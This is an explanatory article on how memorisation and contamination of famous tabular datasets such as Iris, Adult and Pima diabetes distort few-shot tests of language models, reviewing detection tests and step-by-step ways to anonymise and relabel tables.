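# Anonymising and relabelling well-known tabular datasets when testing language models

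## Why famous tables are a poor test of learning from examples

A tabular dataset holds cases in rows and features in columns, with one column, the target, to be predicted from the others. Hospitals, banks and census offices keep many of their records this way. The usual prediction tools are models trained from scratch on the table itself, such as logistic regression or gradient-boosted trees (large collections of small decision trees). Researchers now also give the task to large language models. These work on text, so each row must first be converted to text, a step known as serialisation. *TabLLM* (Hegselmann, Buendia and colleagues, 2022) compared nine serialisation methods and found a plain template hard to beat. The template turns each feature into a short sentence, such as "The age is 42", and adds a question about the target.

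Two real rows show what this looks like. The first flower in the Iris table has a sepal 5.1 cm long and 3.5 cm wide and a petal 1.4 cm long and 0.2 cm wide, and it belongs to the species *Iris setosa*. The first person in the Adult table is 39, works for a state government, has a bachelor's degree, works 40 hours a week and earns no more than $50,000 a year. Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024), in *Elephants Never Forget*, wrote each row as an unfinished conditional. In that format the two rows become (with some of the features left out here):

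```
IF sepal_length = 5.1, sepal_width = 3.5, ... THEN species =

IF Age = 39, WorkClass = State-gov, Education = Bachelors, HoursPerWeek = 40, ... THEN Income =
```

The model has to fill in the value after the last equals sign. In zero-shot prediction, the prompt contains only a description of the task and the unfinished row. In few-shot learning, the prompt also includes some finished rows before the unfinished one (Bordt and colleagues used 20), and the model's weights don't change. Hegselmann and colleagues instead use "few-shot" for a model whose weights they fine-tuned on the labelled rows.

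On the best-known tables, a model that reads 20 completed rows and then fills in 95% of the others correctly may not have worked out the rule from those 20.

### Five tables and their copies

Five datasets turn up again and again in this work.

| Dataset | Rows | Features | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 150 | 4 flower measurements | Which of three iris species |
| Wine | 178 | 13 chemical measurements | Which of three grape varieties |
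| Titanic | 891 with labels | 11, including name, sex, age and ticket class | Whether the passenger survived |
| Pima diabetes | 768 | 8, including glucose, body mass index and age | Whether the woman has diabetes |
| Adult | 48,842 | 14, from the 1994 US census | Whether income exceeds $50,000 a year |

Famous tables are a poor test because they are convenient teaching material and get copied widely online. A table like Iris circulates as a CSV file, which is plain text with commas between the values, so anything that collects text from the web will also collect the table. Tutorials load the file and print its first few lines. People also make new copies from existing ones. The version of Iris on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, comes from a copy on the competition site Kaggle, which came from the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a long-standing public archive. According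 to UCI's page, two of its 150 rows differ from the ones the statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1936, and errors like these are repeated in every copy made from the file.

Adult has 48,842 rows, so its exposure comes from heavy use rather than small size. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* page describes a simple yes-or-no task on a set of "reasonably clean records". Researchers have used it widely, and the archive lists 257 papers for the table that Becker and Kohavi (1996) deposited there. The opening rows are reprinted most often, so a model may have seen them many times and the rest much less often. Iris is so short that this difference hardly arises.

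### One diabetes row, three ways to get it right

The first row of the Pima file describes a 50-year-old woman who has had six pregnancies. Her plasma glucose is 148, her body mass index is 33.6, and the row lists four other values. Her label is 1, meaning diabetes. A model can arrive at that label in three ways.

A model can do well on a famous table by recalling it instead of learning from the examples it is given. The first patient's line in the Pima diabetes file reads 6,148,72,35,0,33.6,0.627,50,1, and it is at the top of every copy. A model trained on enough of those copies can complete the line from memory. A model might also recognise the table and remember roughly which glucose values separate the two classes, without being able to recite any row.

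A model can also use world knowledge to predict the label. A glucose reading of 148 two hours after a sugary drink is above the usual limit of 140, a body mass index of 33.6 counts as obese, and diabetes becomes more common with age. A doctor who had never heard of the Pima table would also lean towards predicting diabetes from these facts. But using this knowledge depends on the feature names and natural units, because 148 is hard to interpret without knowing that it is a glucose reading.

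The last is the pattern in the examples. Suppose the prompt contains the next four rows of the file with the feature names removed. The second column reads 85, 183, 89 and 137, and the labels are 0, 1, 0 and 1. The higher values are labelled 1, and the row to be classified has a fairly high value, 148, so the answer is 1. Logistic regression works in much the same way, and few-shot learning is supposed to demonstrate this ability to infer a pattern from examples.

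Recall, general medical knowledge and the four examples all give the same answer here, so accuracy doesn't show which one the model used. The seventh row of the file is more informative. This woman is 26, her glucose is only 78, and her label is also 1. General medical knowledge and the four examples would both lean towards 0, and only recall points firmly to 1. A single row like this proves little, because a coin toss would get it right half the time. But a model that gets many such rows right is doing better than it could from the features alone.

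A model can also be right without using any of the three. Of the 768 women, 500 do not have diabetes, so answering "no" every time scores 65%. In *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models*, Gorla and Puduppully (2026) retested Tabula-8B, a language model fine-tuned on about four million tables from the web. Its accuracy on a stroke dataset was 94.9%, exactly what it would have scored by always choosing the more common class. It did no better than this baseline on 65 of the 165 datasets, and none of the five earlier papers they surveyed had reported the comparison.

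On the Adult dataset, prior knowledge can account for nearly all of a language model's few-shot score. Hegselmann and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). Their language model scored 0.84 with no labelled rows, and the same with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. Gradient-boosted trees, which have no prior knowledge, scored 0.77 with 16 rows and needed 128 to reach 0.84. Someone who saw only the 16-row comparison would credit the language model with learning quickly from little data, although the rows had not measurably improved its score. On Diabetes, the language model scored 0.68 with no labelled rows and only 0.69 with 16, by which point the trees had overtaken it at 0.72.

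It is harder to say whether the 0.84 came from world knowledge or from recall. Performance with few or no examples fell when Hegselmann and colleagues attached the wrong names to the columns, and fell further when they scrambled the values. That shows the model was using names and values, but recalling the table would depend on them too. One of the model's mistakes is better evidence. It gave a master's degree more weight than a doctorate, while a logistic regression trained on the full table did the opposite. That looks more like rough general knowledge about pay than recall, though Adult had been public for 26 years by then and some exposure is hard to exclude.

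### Contamination and memorisation

Contamination means that the evaluation data, or something close to it, was in the model's training data. Memorisation means that the model can reproduce parts of the dataset verbatim. Bordt and colleagues treat memorisation as the extreme case, in which a table recurs so often in the training text that the model can generate it consistently. GPT-4, for example, could write out the entire Iris dataset. Contamination and memorisation often occur together, but neither implies the other.

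Contamination can be severe and obvious. Gorla and Puduppully found all 753 rows of a dataset on women's employment, including the labels, in Tabula-8B's training corpus, and the model scored 99.6% on that dataset. The effect of contamination on scores can also disappear with further training. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) planted benchmark questions in the training data of small language models, repeating some of them 144 times. The models did better on the planted questions at first, but a 124-million-parameter model lost this advantage completely after training on enough fresh text.

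The forgetting result is less reassuring for famous tables, because the planted items were text questions and, in that experiment, all appeared during one stretch of training. Copies of Iris are scattered across the web, so they will probably recur throughout a model's training. The same study found the strongest overfitting on examples that recurred in this way.

A model can remember part of a table. Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, hid some cells in rows of Adult and Titanic and had models choose the true values from five options. The models beat chance, although they could reproduce almost none of the rows verbatim. Beating chance doesn't take much knowledge of the table, and part of the Titanic result came from knowing how common each value is. Even so, the result shows that a model's failure to reproduce rows doesn't rule out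 memory of the dataset.

The reverse inference, from reproduction to contamination, is safer but can still be wrong. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) collected passages that a model completed word for word, deleted them from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of the deleted passages. Many had near-copies or fragments elsewhere in the data, which still counts as contamination under the definition used here. A stricter filter that also removed partial matches cut the figure to about 1%. Other passages were just predictable. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) likewise found that software licences and other boilerplate make up much of what a small model completes verbatim.

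Many rows in Iris are near-duplicates, so a model can sometimes get the next row right by guessing. A model is very unlikely to guess 0.627, the seventh value in the Pima line above, so one that consistently produces such figures has almost certainly seen the file.

Some leaks are hard to classify as either recall or world knowledge, so an evaluator sometimes has to decide which to call them. In one of Gorla and Puduppully's datasets, the task is to give the day of the week of an exercise session from its date. They found none of the dataset's records in the training corpus, but they found 844 records in unrelated tables that contain both the date 30 November 2021 and the word "Tuesday". They call this task leakage, since the model can get the answer from such records without doing any calendar arithmetic, but it could equally be called world knowledge.

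### How far a model gets with no examples

The contribution of prior knowledge varies with the dataset and the model, so one cannot correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount. Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, tested four models on 31 public datasets, taking up to 1,000 rows from each. They also used other columns as targets, for a total of 316 prediction tasks. On the original targets, GPT-4o-mini's AUC ranged from 0.43, worse than guessing, for telescope signals to 0.91 for judging whether a car is acceptable. Scores also differed between models. On California house prices, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.49 and the larger GPT-4o scored 0.89.

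The subject of a table was a poor guide to how well GPT-4o-mini scored on it. Only 19% of the variation in the model's scores was between datasets, and the rest was between columns of the same dataset. Some columns are hard for any method to predict, and when Ren and colleagues adjusted for this by dividing each score by that of a trained gradient-boosted model, the share between datasets rose to 53%. With or without this adjustment, a few-shot test needs a zero-shot score from the same task, because a neighbouring column may give a completely different one.

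Ren and colleagues take the spread within datasets as a sign that the models had not memorised the rows. This is reasonable, since a model that could recite a row could fill in any of its columns, but it does not rule out weaker exposure, as they acknowledge. On Pima diabetes, for example, GPT-4o scored 0.82 with no labelled rows, about the same as the 0.81 and 0.84 that two conventional baselines reached in Hegselmann and colleagues' experiments after training on the full training portion. The comparison is only rough because the test rows differed. GPT-4o's score could come from knowing a lot about diabetes or from knowing this table.

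Strong zero-shot performance extends beyond a few tables. *Do You Even Need More Data?* (2026) covers 32 datasets, eight of them from after the models' training cutoffs. GPT-4o-mini averaged 0.71 when given no labelled rows, compared with 0.75 for a specialised tabular model given 16.

### Which source should the test measure?

Before changing any column names, an evaluator has to decide which sources of knowledge the model may use, because that determines what to change. For example, a hospital that wants to use a language model on its own unpublished patient records is happy for the model to draw on medical knowledge and the examples in the prompt. If the hospital tests the model on the Pima diabetes file, only recall of that file would mislead it, because the model cannot recall unpublished records. The altered table should therefore keep its meaning but stop resembling the public file,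 so that "glucose = 148" becomes something like "blood sugar after two hours = 150".

A researcher who wants to know whether a model can learn a rule from examples has to remove medical cues from the prompt, or they could mistake medical knowledge for learning. The column "blood sugar" becomes "X2", and the reading becomes 0.85, its distance above the average in standard deviations. A hospital choosing a model would underrate one that might work well for it if it tested with these labels, because the model couldn't apply its medical knowledge.

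## Testing whether a model already knows a dataset

An evaluator can learn a lot about what a model knows of a table before altering it. In an earlier workshop version of their paper, Bordt and colleagues note that a model may know the table's layout, such as its column names and permitted values, may have learned how the columns vary together, or may have memorised actual rows. Checking whether the model knows the column names takes a minute, while checking for memorised rows takes a few hundred prompts and some judgement.

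### Column names, values and sample rows

The quickest check is to ask the model about the dataset in a chat window and compare its answer with the documentation. GPT-4, for instance, correctly lists the values that Occupation can take in the Adult dataset.

A model's denial in a chat is much weaker evidence about whether it knows a dataset. When asked for the columns of FICO, a credit-risk table that can be downloaded only after signing a data-use agreement, GPT-4 replied that it did not know them because it had never seen the dataset. Bordt and colleagues then used a prompt that listed the columns of Iris, Adult, Titanic and two other tables, followed by the name FICO and its first column. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 completed the list, including names like MSinceOldestTradeOpen. Bordt and colleagues call this zero-knowledge prompting. The examples come from other tables, so they show the model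 the task without revealing anything about the table under test.

A model's knowledge of a dataset's column names is weak evidence that it has memorised the rows. FICO's owner never put the file on the open web, but researchers have discussed the dataset in published papers, so its column names are public. Both models knew FICO's column names and values but failed every test for memorised rows. People do confuse these two kinds of evidence. *Limited Reference, Reliable Generation* (2025) reports that GPT-4o recovered the column names of a heart-disease table and wrote realistic rows for it, and takes the exact spelling of fields such as ST_Slope and RestingECG as a sign of memorisation. But the spellings are evidence only that GPT-4o knew the column names, and it could have written realistic rows without copying them.

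With slightly more effort, the evaluator can have the model write sample rows and compare them with the file. More than half of the diabetes rows that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced were exact copies of real ones. On Adult, GPT-3.5 produced no exact copies. Its rows matched the closest real row on an average of 13.3 of 15 columns, but real Adult rows already match their closest neighbour on an average of 12.7, so GPT-3.5 seems to have learned what Adult rows look like without memorising them. About 11% of GPT-4's Adult samples were copies, largely of the first ten rows of the file, repeated many times.

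### Four tests for memorised rows

Bordt and colleagues' four tests rely on a famous table having one standard CSV file.

**Header test.** The prompt contains the column names and the first few lines of the file, and breaks off in the middle of a line. One prompt for the Adult dataset stops inside a job title, at `Divorced, Handlers-cleane`. The model has to finish the line and continue with the rows that follow. Bordt and colleagues cut each file in its second, fourth, sixth and eighth rows and keep the best attempt. A model passes if it gets at least the next row right. In practice, the models completed either many rows or none.

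In the **row completion test**, the prompt contains 15 consecutive rows from a random place in the file, and the model has to write the next row exactly.

In the **feature completion test**, the prompt gives a whole row except for one value that is nearly unique to that row. On Titanic, the missing value is the passenger's name. On the diabetes table, it is the pedigree function, a family-history score with up to three decimals. On Adult, it is fnlwgt, a census weight that estimates how many people the row represents.

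The **first token test** uses the same prompt as row completion but scores only the first token of the answer (a token is the chunk of text that a model reads or writes at a time, often a word or a few digits). The baseline is the higher of two scores, one from always guessing the most common first token and the other from a classical model that predicts the first token from the preceding rows.

GPT-4's results on six tables look like this:

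| Table | Header test | Rows completed | Near-unique values completed | First tokens right (score to beat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic | Passed | 222 of 250 | 236 of 250 | – |
| Iris | Passed | 125 of 136 | – | 96% (50%) |
| Wine | Passed | 84 of 164 | 131 of 178 | – |
| Diabetes | Passed | 79 of 250 | 243 of 250 | 38% (25%) |
| Adult | Passed | 0 of 250 | 0 of 250 | 27% (26%) |
| FICO | Failed | 2 of 250 | 14 of 250 | 31% (47%) |

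A dash marks a test that cannot work on that dataset. Iris has no column whose values are nearly unique. Each line of the Wine file starts with the class, and the file is sorted by class, so a classical model predicts the first token correctly 95% of the time. A language model's accuracy on that token therefore cannot show whether it has memorised the file.

Adult is unusual because GPT-4 could continue the opening of the file but could not produce a single row from further in. The first token test also suggests that GPT-4 had not memorised the later rows. The rows of Adult are in random order, so a model that has not memorised them can do no better than guess the most common token, and GPT-4 did almost exactly that. These results are consistent with people reprinting the opening rows far more often than the rest. An evaluator who ran only the header test would think that GPT-4 had memorised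 the whole table, and one who ran only row completion might think it had never seen Adult.

The tests come in a Python package called tabmemcheck. It needs only the model's text replies, so it also works on models that a company offers through a paid interface. Its developers wrote the chat prompts for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so a newer chat model could fail a test because the prompt does not suit it. For models other than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the package's PyPI page, *Testing Language Models for Memorization of Tabular Data*, recommends testing the base model, the version from before chat training.

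### Reading the counts

A raw count of correct completions means little without looking at the table. GPT-4 completed 92% of the Iris rows and only 32% (243) of the diabetes rows, but the diabetes result is at least as good evidence of memory. Iris has many near-duplicate rows, whereas the diabetes file has about 517 different pedigree values among its 768 rows, so picking one of those values at random would be right less than once in 250 tries.

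Duplicate rows can lead a model to correct completions even if it hasn't memorised the dataset. One of the FICO rows that GPT-4 completed consists of the number −9 repeated, and the file contains many copies of that row. Bordt and colleagues rightly didn't count it as evidence. For reasons like this, they judged each result by hand instead of setting a cut-off. They marked GPT-3.5's 35 of 136 Iris rows as ambiguous, which seems fair. They also marked its 18 of 250 diabetes rows as ambiguous, which looks too cautious because they write that even a few correct rows from that table would be strong evidence. GPT-3.5 also completed 237 of 250 pedigree values from the diabetes table.

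GPT-4 completed fewer diabetes rows (79) than pedigree values (243) because completing a row requires knowing which patient comes next in the file, which can't be worked out from the previous 15 patients. To complete a value, the model only has to recognise the patient in the prompt. Exact scoring also misses some evidence of memory. In a Titanic prompt that Bordt and colleagues print, the rows run up to passenger 627, and the model continues with the name, age, ticket number and fare of a Mr. Guentcho Bostandyeff as passenger 628. He is passenger 629 in the file, so the answer counts as wrong, even though the model could not have made up those details.

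Passing one of these tests is strong evidence that a model has memorised the dataset, but failing is only weak evidence that it has not. The tests' statistical power is unknown, and a model may have memorised rows that a particular prompt does not elicit. Similarly, GPT-4 had memorised the FICO column names but answered in a chat that it had not. Bordt and colleagues also ran the header and row completion tests on five open models with between 7 and 405 billion parameters. Most could continue the opening rows of the famous tables, but there was hardly any sign that any of them had memorised later rows, except in Iris. The models may have memorised less than GPT-4 had, or the prompts may have elicited less of what they had memorised.

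### An automatic verdict for fifteen models

Judging by hand is slow when there are many models and tables. *Detection of Large Language Model Contamination with Tabular Data* (Ronval, Dupont and Nijssen, 2025) replaces it with a rule that a program can apply, and reports nine tests on 15 models and nine tables. Three tests concern the table's layout, such as asking the model to list the columns or to name the dataset from them. The other six use rows or values, such as asking it to name the dataset from four examples or to fill in the last three columns of a row.

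When the correct answer is made of words, the program checks them against an English dictionary. If any are not in the dictionary, the model passes by producing one of them, because it is unlikely to write a word like "fnlwgt" by chance. If all the words are in the dictionary, the model must produce every one. When the test asks for the missing values in a row, each value must appear exactly. Ronval and colleagues also cap the length of each answer, because a long enough answer may contain the right word by luck.

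A model could pass without knowing the table if some of its abbreviations are common to many tables. To check for this, Ronval and colleagues included a table on thyroid cancer that came out long after the training cutoff of every model. None of the 15 models passed a test on it. This suggests that false positives are rare, although one such table is a weak control.

They then scored each model between 0 and 1 according to the contamination they detected. Gemini 1.0 scored highest at 0.60, followed by GPT-4o at 0.59 and GPT-4 at 0.57. Llama 3, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, scored 0.51, Llama 2 scored 0.22, and T0 scored lowest at 0.01. Ronval and colleagues conclude that larger and more closed models are more likely to be contaminated. The ranking fits that conclusion, but it may partly reflect how well a model follows instructions, as they acknowledge when discussing why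 newer versions score higher. Size also cannot fully explain the scores, because T0 has more parameters than Llama 3.

Some low scores clearly have nothing to do with knowledge. Gemini 1.5 often replied that it lacked the information to answer where Gemini 1.0 had passed, and Gemma 2 wrote program code when asked for the name of a dataset. The same problem affected an extra test, in which models read 100 rows from each table and said which were genuine. Half the rows had one value swapped in from another row. Gemini 1.5 averaged 70% and most open models about 50%, which is chance, but Gemma got 17%. A model can only score that far below chance if it answers with something other than yes or no.

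Ronval and colleagues warn about false negatives for this sort of reason. They nevertheless conclude by recommending that researchers use any model on which the tests find no contamination, so that the results will be free of bias. This conflicts with their warning, because a model that declines to answer would pass the tests even if it had seen the dataset.

### Multiple choice instead of recitation

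The multiple-choice test of Silvestri and colleagues, from the previous section, may detect weaker knowledge of a table, because choosing an answer is easier than writing it out. They first published the paper in October 2025 as *Evaluating Latent Knowledge of Public Tabular Datasets in Large Language Models* and have since revised it heavily. The description here follows the revised version.

In a completion question, the model sees a row with about a fifth of its values hidden, though never the target, and has to choose the true values from five options. In an existence question, it sees five full rows, four of which have had about a fifth of their values replaced, and has to pick the genuine one. The wrong values in both kinds of question come from the same columns of the table, so each looks plausible on its own. Random guessing scores 20%.

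A program chooses the questions and favours unusual rows, because anyone with a rough idea of the table could easily fill in a common type of row. It picks small groups of columns at random, works out how rare each row's values are in those columns, and averages the results over several rounds. The rows with the highest scores go into the pool it draws questions from.

Each model answers 200 questions of each kind on four versions of the table:

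- The *real* version is the table as published.
- The *like* version keeps each column's values at their usual frequencies but draws every cell separately, so the rows describe people or flowers that never existed.
- The *swapped* version exchanges each category for another one throughout its column and turns the numeric scales upside down.
- The *obfuscated* version renames the columns f1, f2 and so on, replaces the categories with codes such as c0, and leaves the name of the dataset out of the prompt. Ordinary numbers stay as they are.

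All four versions use the same rows and hide the same columns, so a change in the score comes from the alteration, not from harder questions.

Silvestri and colleagues compare each model with three baselines. The first guesses at random. The second always picks the option whose values are most common in their columns. The third picks at random but gives better odds to options with more common values. To beat the second and third baselines, a model must know more than which values are common.

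Silvestri and colleagues use McNemar's test to decide whether a model beats a baseline. The test looks only at the questions where one was right and the other wrong. Suppose the model gets 80 of 200 questions right, the random guesser gets 40, and both get the same 16 right. The model alone was then right on 64 questions and the guesser alone on 24. If the model were guessing too, those 88 questions should split about evenly, and a split this lopsided in its favour would happen less than 0.01% of the time. Silvestri and colleagues require less than 1%. If the model instead got 56 questions right, 11 of them shared with the guesser, the split would be 45 to 29. That happens by luck about 4% of the time, so the model wouldn't count as beating the guesser, even though its 28% accuracy is above chance.

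They found contamination by this standard in four of the eight public tables they tried. All six of their models, which ranged from 7 to 70 billion parameters, beat random guessing on Adult and Titanic. Five did so on a table of credit card defaults and four on Iris. They detected no contamination in the diabetes, mushroom, blood donation or telescope signal tables, or in a synthetic table they made as a control. Larger models generally scored higher.

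Silvestri and colleagues also ran the tests of Bordt and colleagues and found almost no sign of memorisation except on Iris, where one model with 32 billion parameters completed 182 of 250 rows. They conclude that reciting rows is a coarse measure of contamination. That is probably right, but their comparison overstates how coarse it is. Their models failed the header test on Titanic every time, whereas Bordt and colleagues found that Llama 3 70B and other open models passed it. They also report that the model that completed 182 Iris rows got no first tokens right on Iris, which is impossible if those rows were correct. They probably ran or scored these tests differently from Bordt and colleagues.

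### Is beating chance enough?

Silvestri and colleagues count a model as contaminated if it beats random guessing on the real table, but general knowledge can also help a model do that. One of their sample questions describes a man in the Adult data who has a professional degree, works 67 hours a week and earns more than $50,000. The model has to choose his occupation, age and capital loss together. One option gives his occupation as professional, one as clerical, and three as farming or fishing. Someone who had never heard of the Adult dataset would choose the professional, and would almost certainly be right.

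The altered versions help to work out what a model is using. These are the completion scores of the largest model, a Llama with 70 billion parameters:

| Table | Real | Like | Swapped | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 72% | 57% | 23% | 19% |
| Titanic | 57% | 54% | 12% | 28% |
| Credit default | 39% | 23% | 32% | 68% |
| Iris | 53% | 25% | 12% | 17% |
| Diabetes | 18% | 18% | 14% | 42% |

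The Titanic score barely falls when the passengers are made up. The model cannot be remembering passengers who never existed, so most of its score must come from knowing which values are common. On Adult the drop is larger, but none of the six models beat the frequency baselines there. The existence questions gave similar results. The largest model picked the genuine Adult row 52% of the time, and the made-up row treated as genuine 49% of the time. It may have learned the frequencies from the table, but it could also know them roughly from elsewhere, since it is common knowledge that workers of 35 outnumber workers of 80.

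The credit table results are even harder to explain by memory. Four of the six models scored higher when the names and the dataset's identity were hidden. Several columns hold the same customer's bills for successive months, so a model can pick the option that fits the neighbouring numbers without any information about what they mean. Scores also drop sharply when more of the row is missing. The 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 81% to 28% when half the columns were hidden instead of a fifth. On the diabetes table, three models beat chance only after the names were removed, which is odd, but recall of the file is a very unlikely explanation.

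Iris provides the strongest evidence of contamination. Scores fall to near chance when the rows describe invented flowers, so knowing the frequencies isn't enough to score well. But knowing that *Iris setosa* is a small flower would also help with the real rows and not with the altered ones. None of the four versions separates recall of a row from general knowledge of how its columns are related, because every alteration that spoils one also spoils the other. Separating them would require rows from a comparable table that the model cannot have seen. The difference may not matter much on Iris, since a model probably knows the length of a setosa sepal mainly from Fisher's table.

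Silvestri and colleagues answer this kind of objection by grading the evidence. Beating random guessing is enough for a detection, beating the frequency baselines strengthens the case, and the scores on the altered versions indicate what kind of knowledge is behind it. They add that contamination is a problem even if it doesn't raise the score on the prediction task, because the benchmark no longer guarantees unseen data. That concern doesn't apply to a model that just knows professionals have professional degrees, but their lowest grade of evidence doesn't distinguish such a model from a contaminated one. Their yes-or-no register of contaminated tables omits the grades, so a reader who wants to use it will need to go back to the scores.

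The first version made stronger claims. It lacked frequency baselines, a swapped version, Iris and the diabetes table. It reported that every model failed the existence questions and concluded that models "do not remember data, but they remember meaning". The revised version finds that larger models beat chance on some existence questions, and it adds Iris, a table made almost entirely of numbers, to the list of contaminated datasets. It also states that the method can show contamination but never its absence. For example, the test found no contamination from the diabetes table in any of the six models, although Bordt and colleagues found that Llama 3 70B could continue the opening rows of that file.

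### When the training data is known

All of these tests infer what was in the training data from how the model behaves. Researchers can check such inferences if they do the training themselves. *Tab-MIA* (2025) does this for membership inference, which estimates whether a given text was in the training data, usually from the probabilities that the model assigns to its words. The benchmark has five collections of tables, each written out in six text formats. *Tab-MIA* reports that membership inference methods mostly reached an AUC near 0.9 after as few as three passes of fine-tuning. They were less accurate on wordier formats such as HTML and JSON. Capano and Böhler, in *Probing Memorization of Tabular In-Context Learning*, also fine-tune on known rows, but study models built specially for tables. Fine-tuning on a table exposes a model to it much more heavily than including it in a web crawl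 does, so high scores here don't show that the methods would work as well for Iris in GPT-4. The methods that use word probabilities also can't be applied to a model that returns only text.

The most direct check is to search the training data. This is possible for Tabula-8B because its developers released the corpus of tables they fine-tuned it on. Gorla and Puduppully searched the corpus for the ten datasets on which the model was most accurate and found some form of leakage for eight.

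The search needs some care because copies of a table differ in small ways. All the rows of the dataset on women's employment were in the corpus, but the column for the number of older children is called kids618 in the test file and k618 in the copy. A search for rows with identical column names would have missed them. For a dataset on Pokémon types, Gorla and Puduppully searched for the 98 test cases that a comparison model had got wrong and found all of them in the corpus with their correct labels. The corpus also contained bitcoin prices for a given day in as many as four places, including the closing price that the model was supposed to predict.

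They also have some evidence that contamination affected the scores. The comparison model started from the same base model as Tabula-8B but was trained on general instructions and some examples of the answer format instead of the corpus of tables. Tabula-8B beat it by 17.9 percentage points on 12 datasets of stock and other financial prices, which websites copy widely, but had no advantage on 14 other datasets with the same answer format. It is hard to see why a general skill with tables would help only with financial prices, but the two groups differ in more than their exposure, so this doesn't prove that contamination caused the gap.

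Even with an open corpus, an evaluator can't rule out that a model already knows the answers. This corpus fills about 150 large archives, and Gorla and Puduppully could only look for particular names, values and columns, so their search can show that a dataset is present but not that it is absent. Even a thorough search for the rows of the exercise dataset from the previous section would have missed its leaked weekdays, which were in unrelated tables. Renaming Workout_Date to X1 and Workout_Day to Y would hide the dataset well enough, but the model could still read "11/30/2021" and answer "Tuesday". To remove that clue, the evaluator has to change the dates themselves.

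## Changing names, values and prompts step by step

An evaluator can replace each date with a count of days from a start date that the prompt leaves out, so that a model can't read "11/30/2021" and answer "Tuesday". For example, 30 November 2021 might become day 412. The data still has a weekly cycle, since counts that differ by a multiple of seven fall on the same weekday, but the model has to find it in the examples. Moving every date forward by 14 days would achieve very little, because each date would keep its weekday and the model could still work it out from the calendar.

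Most columns are easier to disguise than dates. To disguise a whole table, an evaluator changes, in turn, the prompt, the unique identifiers, the feature names, the categories, the numbers and the order of the rows and columns. Few tests need every change. The evaluator needs to make the same changes to the example rows, the test rows and the classical baseline's copy of the table.

### Four standard formats

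Bordt and colleagues combined these changes into four formats. Each format after the first keeps the changes from the one before it and adds more.

- *Original* keeps the feature names and values exactly as they are in the CSV file, and the prompt tells the model where the data come from.
- *Perturbed* alters individual digits at random. Every non-zero value changes in at least one digit, and the relative error is about 1%. Values keep their format, so a glucose reading of 148 can become 149 but not 148.7. Names, observation numbers and other unique identifiers get values that don't occur in the real table. The prompt still names the dataset.
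- *Task* replaces feature names with synonyms ("BMI" becomes "Body Mass Index") and recodes categories ("0" becomes "False", "United-States" becomes "USA"). It rounds numbers to two decimal places, with a little more noise, unless that would interfere with their meaning. A generic prompt describes the task without naming the dataset.
- *Statistical* renames the features X1 to Xn, turns categories into numbers, and standardises every column to a mean of zero and a constant variance. The prompt mentions only a target variable and some inputs.

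Their package, tabmemcheck, can load several popular tables in all four formats, according to its PyPI page. Bordt and colleagues also print some Iris rows as an illustration. The first flower looks like this:

| Format | Sepal length | Sepal width | Petal length | Petal width | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.1 | 3.5 | 1.4 | 0.2 | Iris-setosa |
| Perturbed | 5.2 | 3.4 | 1.3 | 0.2 | Iris-setosa |
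| Task | 5.21 | 3.43 | 1.30 | 0.19 | Setosa |
| Statistical | 2.65 | −2.76 | 4.69 | 4.33 | 0 |

The illustration departs from the definitions in a few places. The petal width of 0.2 is unchanged in the perturbed row, for a reason explained below. The task prompt should contain no hint of the dataset. The Wine prompt contains none, but the Iris prompt still asks for the species "of the Iris flowering plant", which makes the dataset easy to identify. It also gives the number of species incorrectly as four.

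### The prompt

In their prompt for the original diabetes table, Bordt and colleagues cast the model as a board-certified doctor, name the archive that hosts the file, and state that a US health institute collected the data in 1990. The archive, institute and year don't help the model judge a patient, so an evaluator can delete them in any anonymised test. The doctor role may lead the model to use medical knowledge. A hospital would therefore keep it, but a researcher who wants to test learning from examples would remove it, along with the word "diabetes".

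Deleting the dataset's name hides little by itself, since a model can recognise the table from its rows. *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* reports a test of this from August 2026. For each class in turn, the prompt contained examples of every other class, and the model had to label the rows of the missing one. Eight conventional learners scored zero because they cannot output a label that was not in their training data. The language model labelled the missing classes of Iris and a breast cancer table almost perfectly, and did well on Wine too. For Iris, the fact that *setosa* has small petals could be enough to produce the missing label. Even so, the label came from outside the examples, and an evaluator who wants to measure learning from the examples has to prevent that.

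After this step, the Iris prompt might be (again with some features left out):

```
Predict the kind of flower from its measurements.
IF sepal_length = 5.1, sepal_width = 3.5, ... THEN species =
```

### Unique identifiers

A model that has memorised a dataset could use an identifier, such as a passenger's name in Titanic, to recall the label for that row. The evaluator can delete the name column or replace the names with invented ones. Deleting it is simpler but also removes the titles, which carry useful information. For example, "Master" marks a boy, and boys were more likely than men to get a place in a lifeboat. Invented names with the same titles keep that information.

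Adult's census weight, fnlwgt, doesn't look like an identifier, but it is nearly unique to each row. It carries almost no information about income, so little is lost by deleting it. Renaming the column is not enough, because its values remain. In a sample question from Silvestri and colleagues' obfuscated version, the weight 198654 still appears under the name f3. The risk may be small for GPT-4, which could not complete these weights, but there is no reason to take it.

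The Kaggle copy of Iris has an Id column, absent from the UCI copy, that numbers the flowers from 1 to 150. The file lists the species one after another, so every flower with an Id up to 50 is *setosa*, and a decision tree could classify every flower from the Id alone. Testers need to remove this column even if they aren't worried about memorisation.

### Feature names

An evaluator who wants the model to use its general knowledge should replace column names with synonyms. The name DiabetesPedigreeFunction rarely occurs outside discussions of the Pima table. "Family history score" means much the same and is less likely to identify the dataset. Similarly, FICO's MSinceOldestTradeOpen could become "months since the oldest account opened".

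Synonyms don't disguise a table whose subject identifies it. Bordt and colleagues rename sepal_length to "Length of Sepal (cm)", but a table with the lengths and widths of sepals and petals is almost certainly Iris, whatever the wording. An evaluator can't hide Iris and keep its meaning, so another table would be a better choice for a test that has to keep the meaning.

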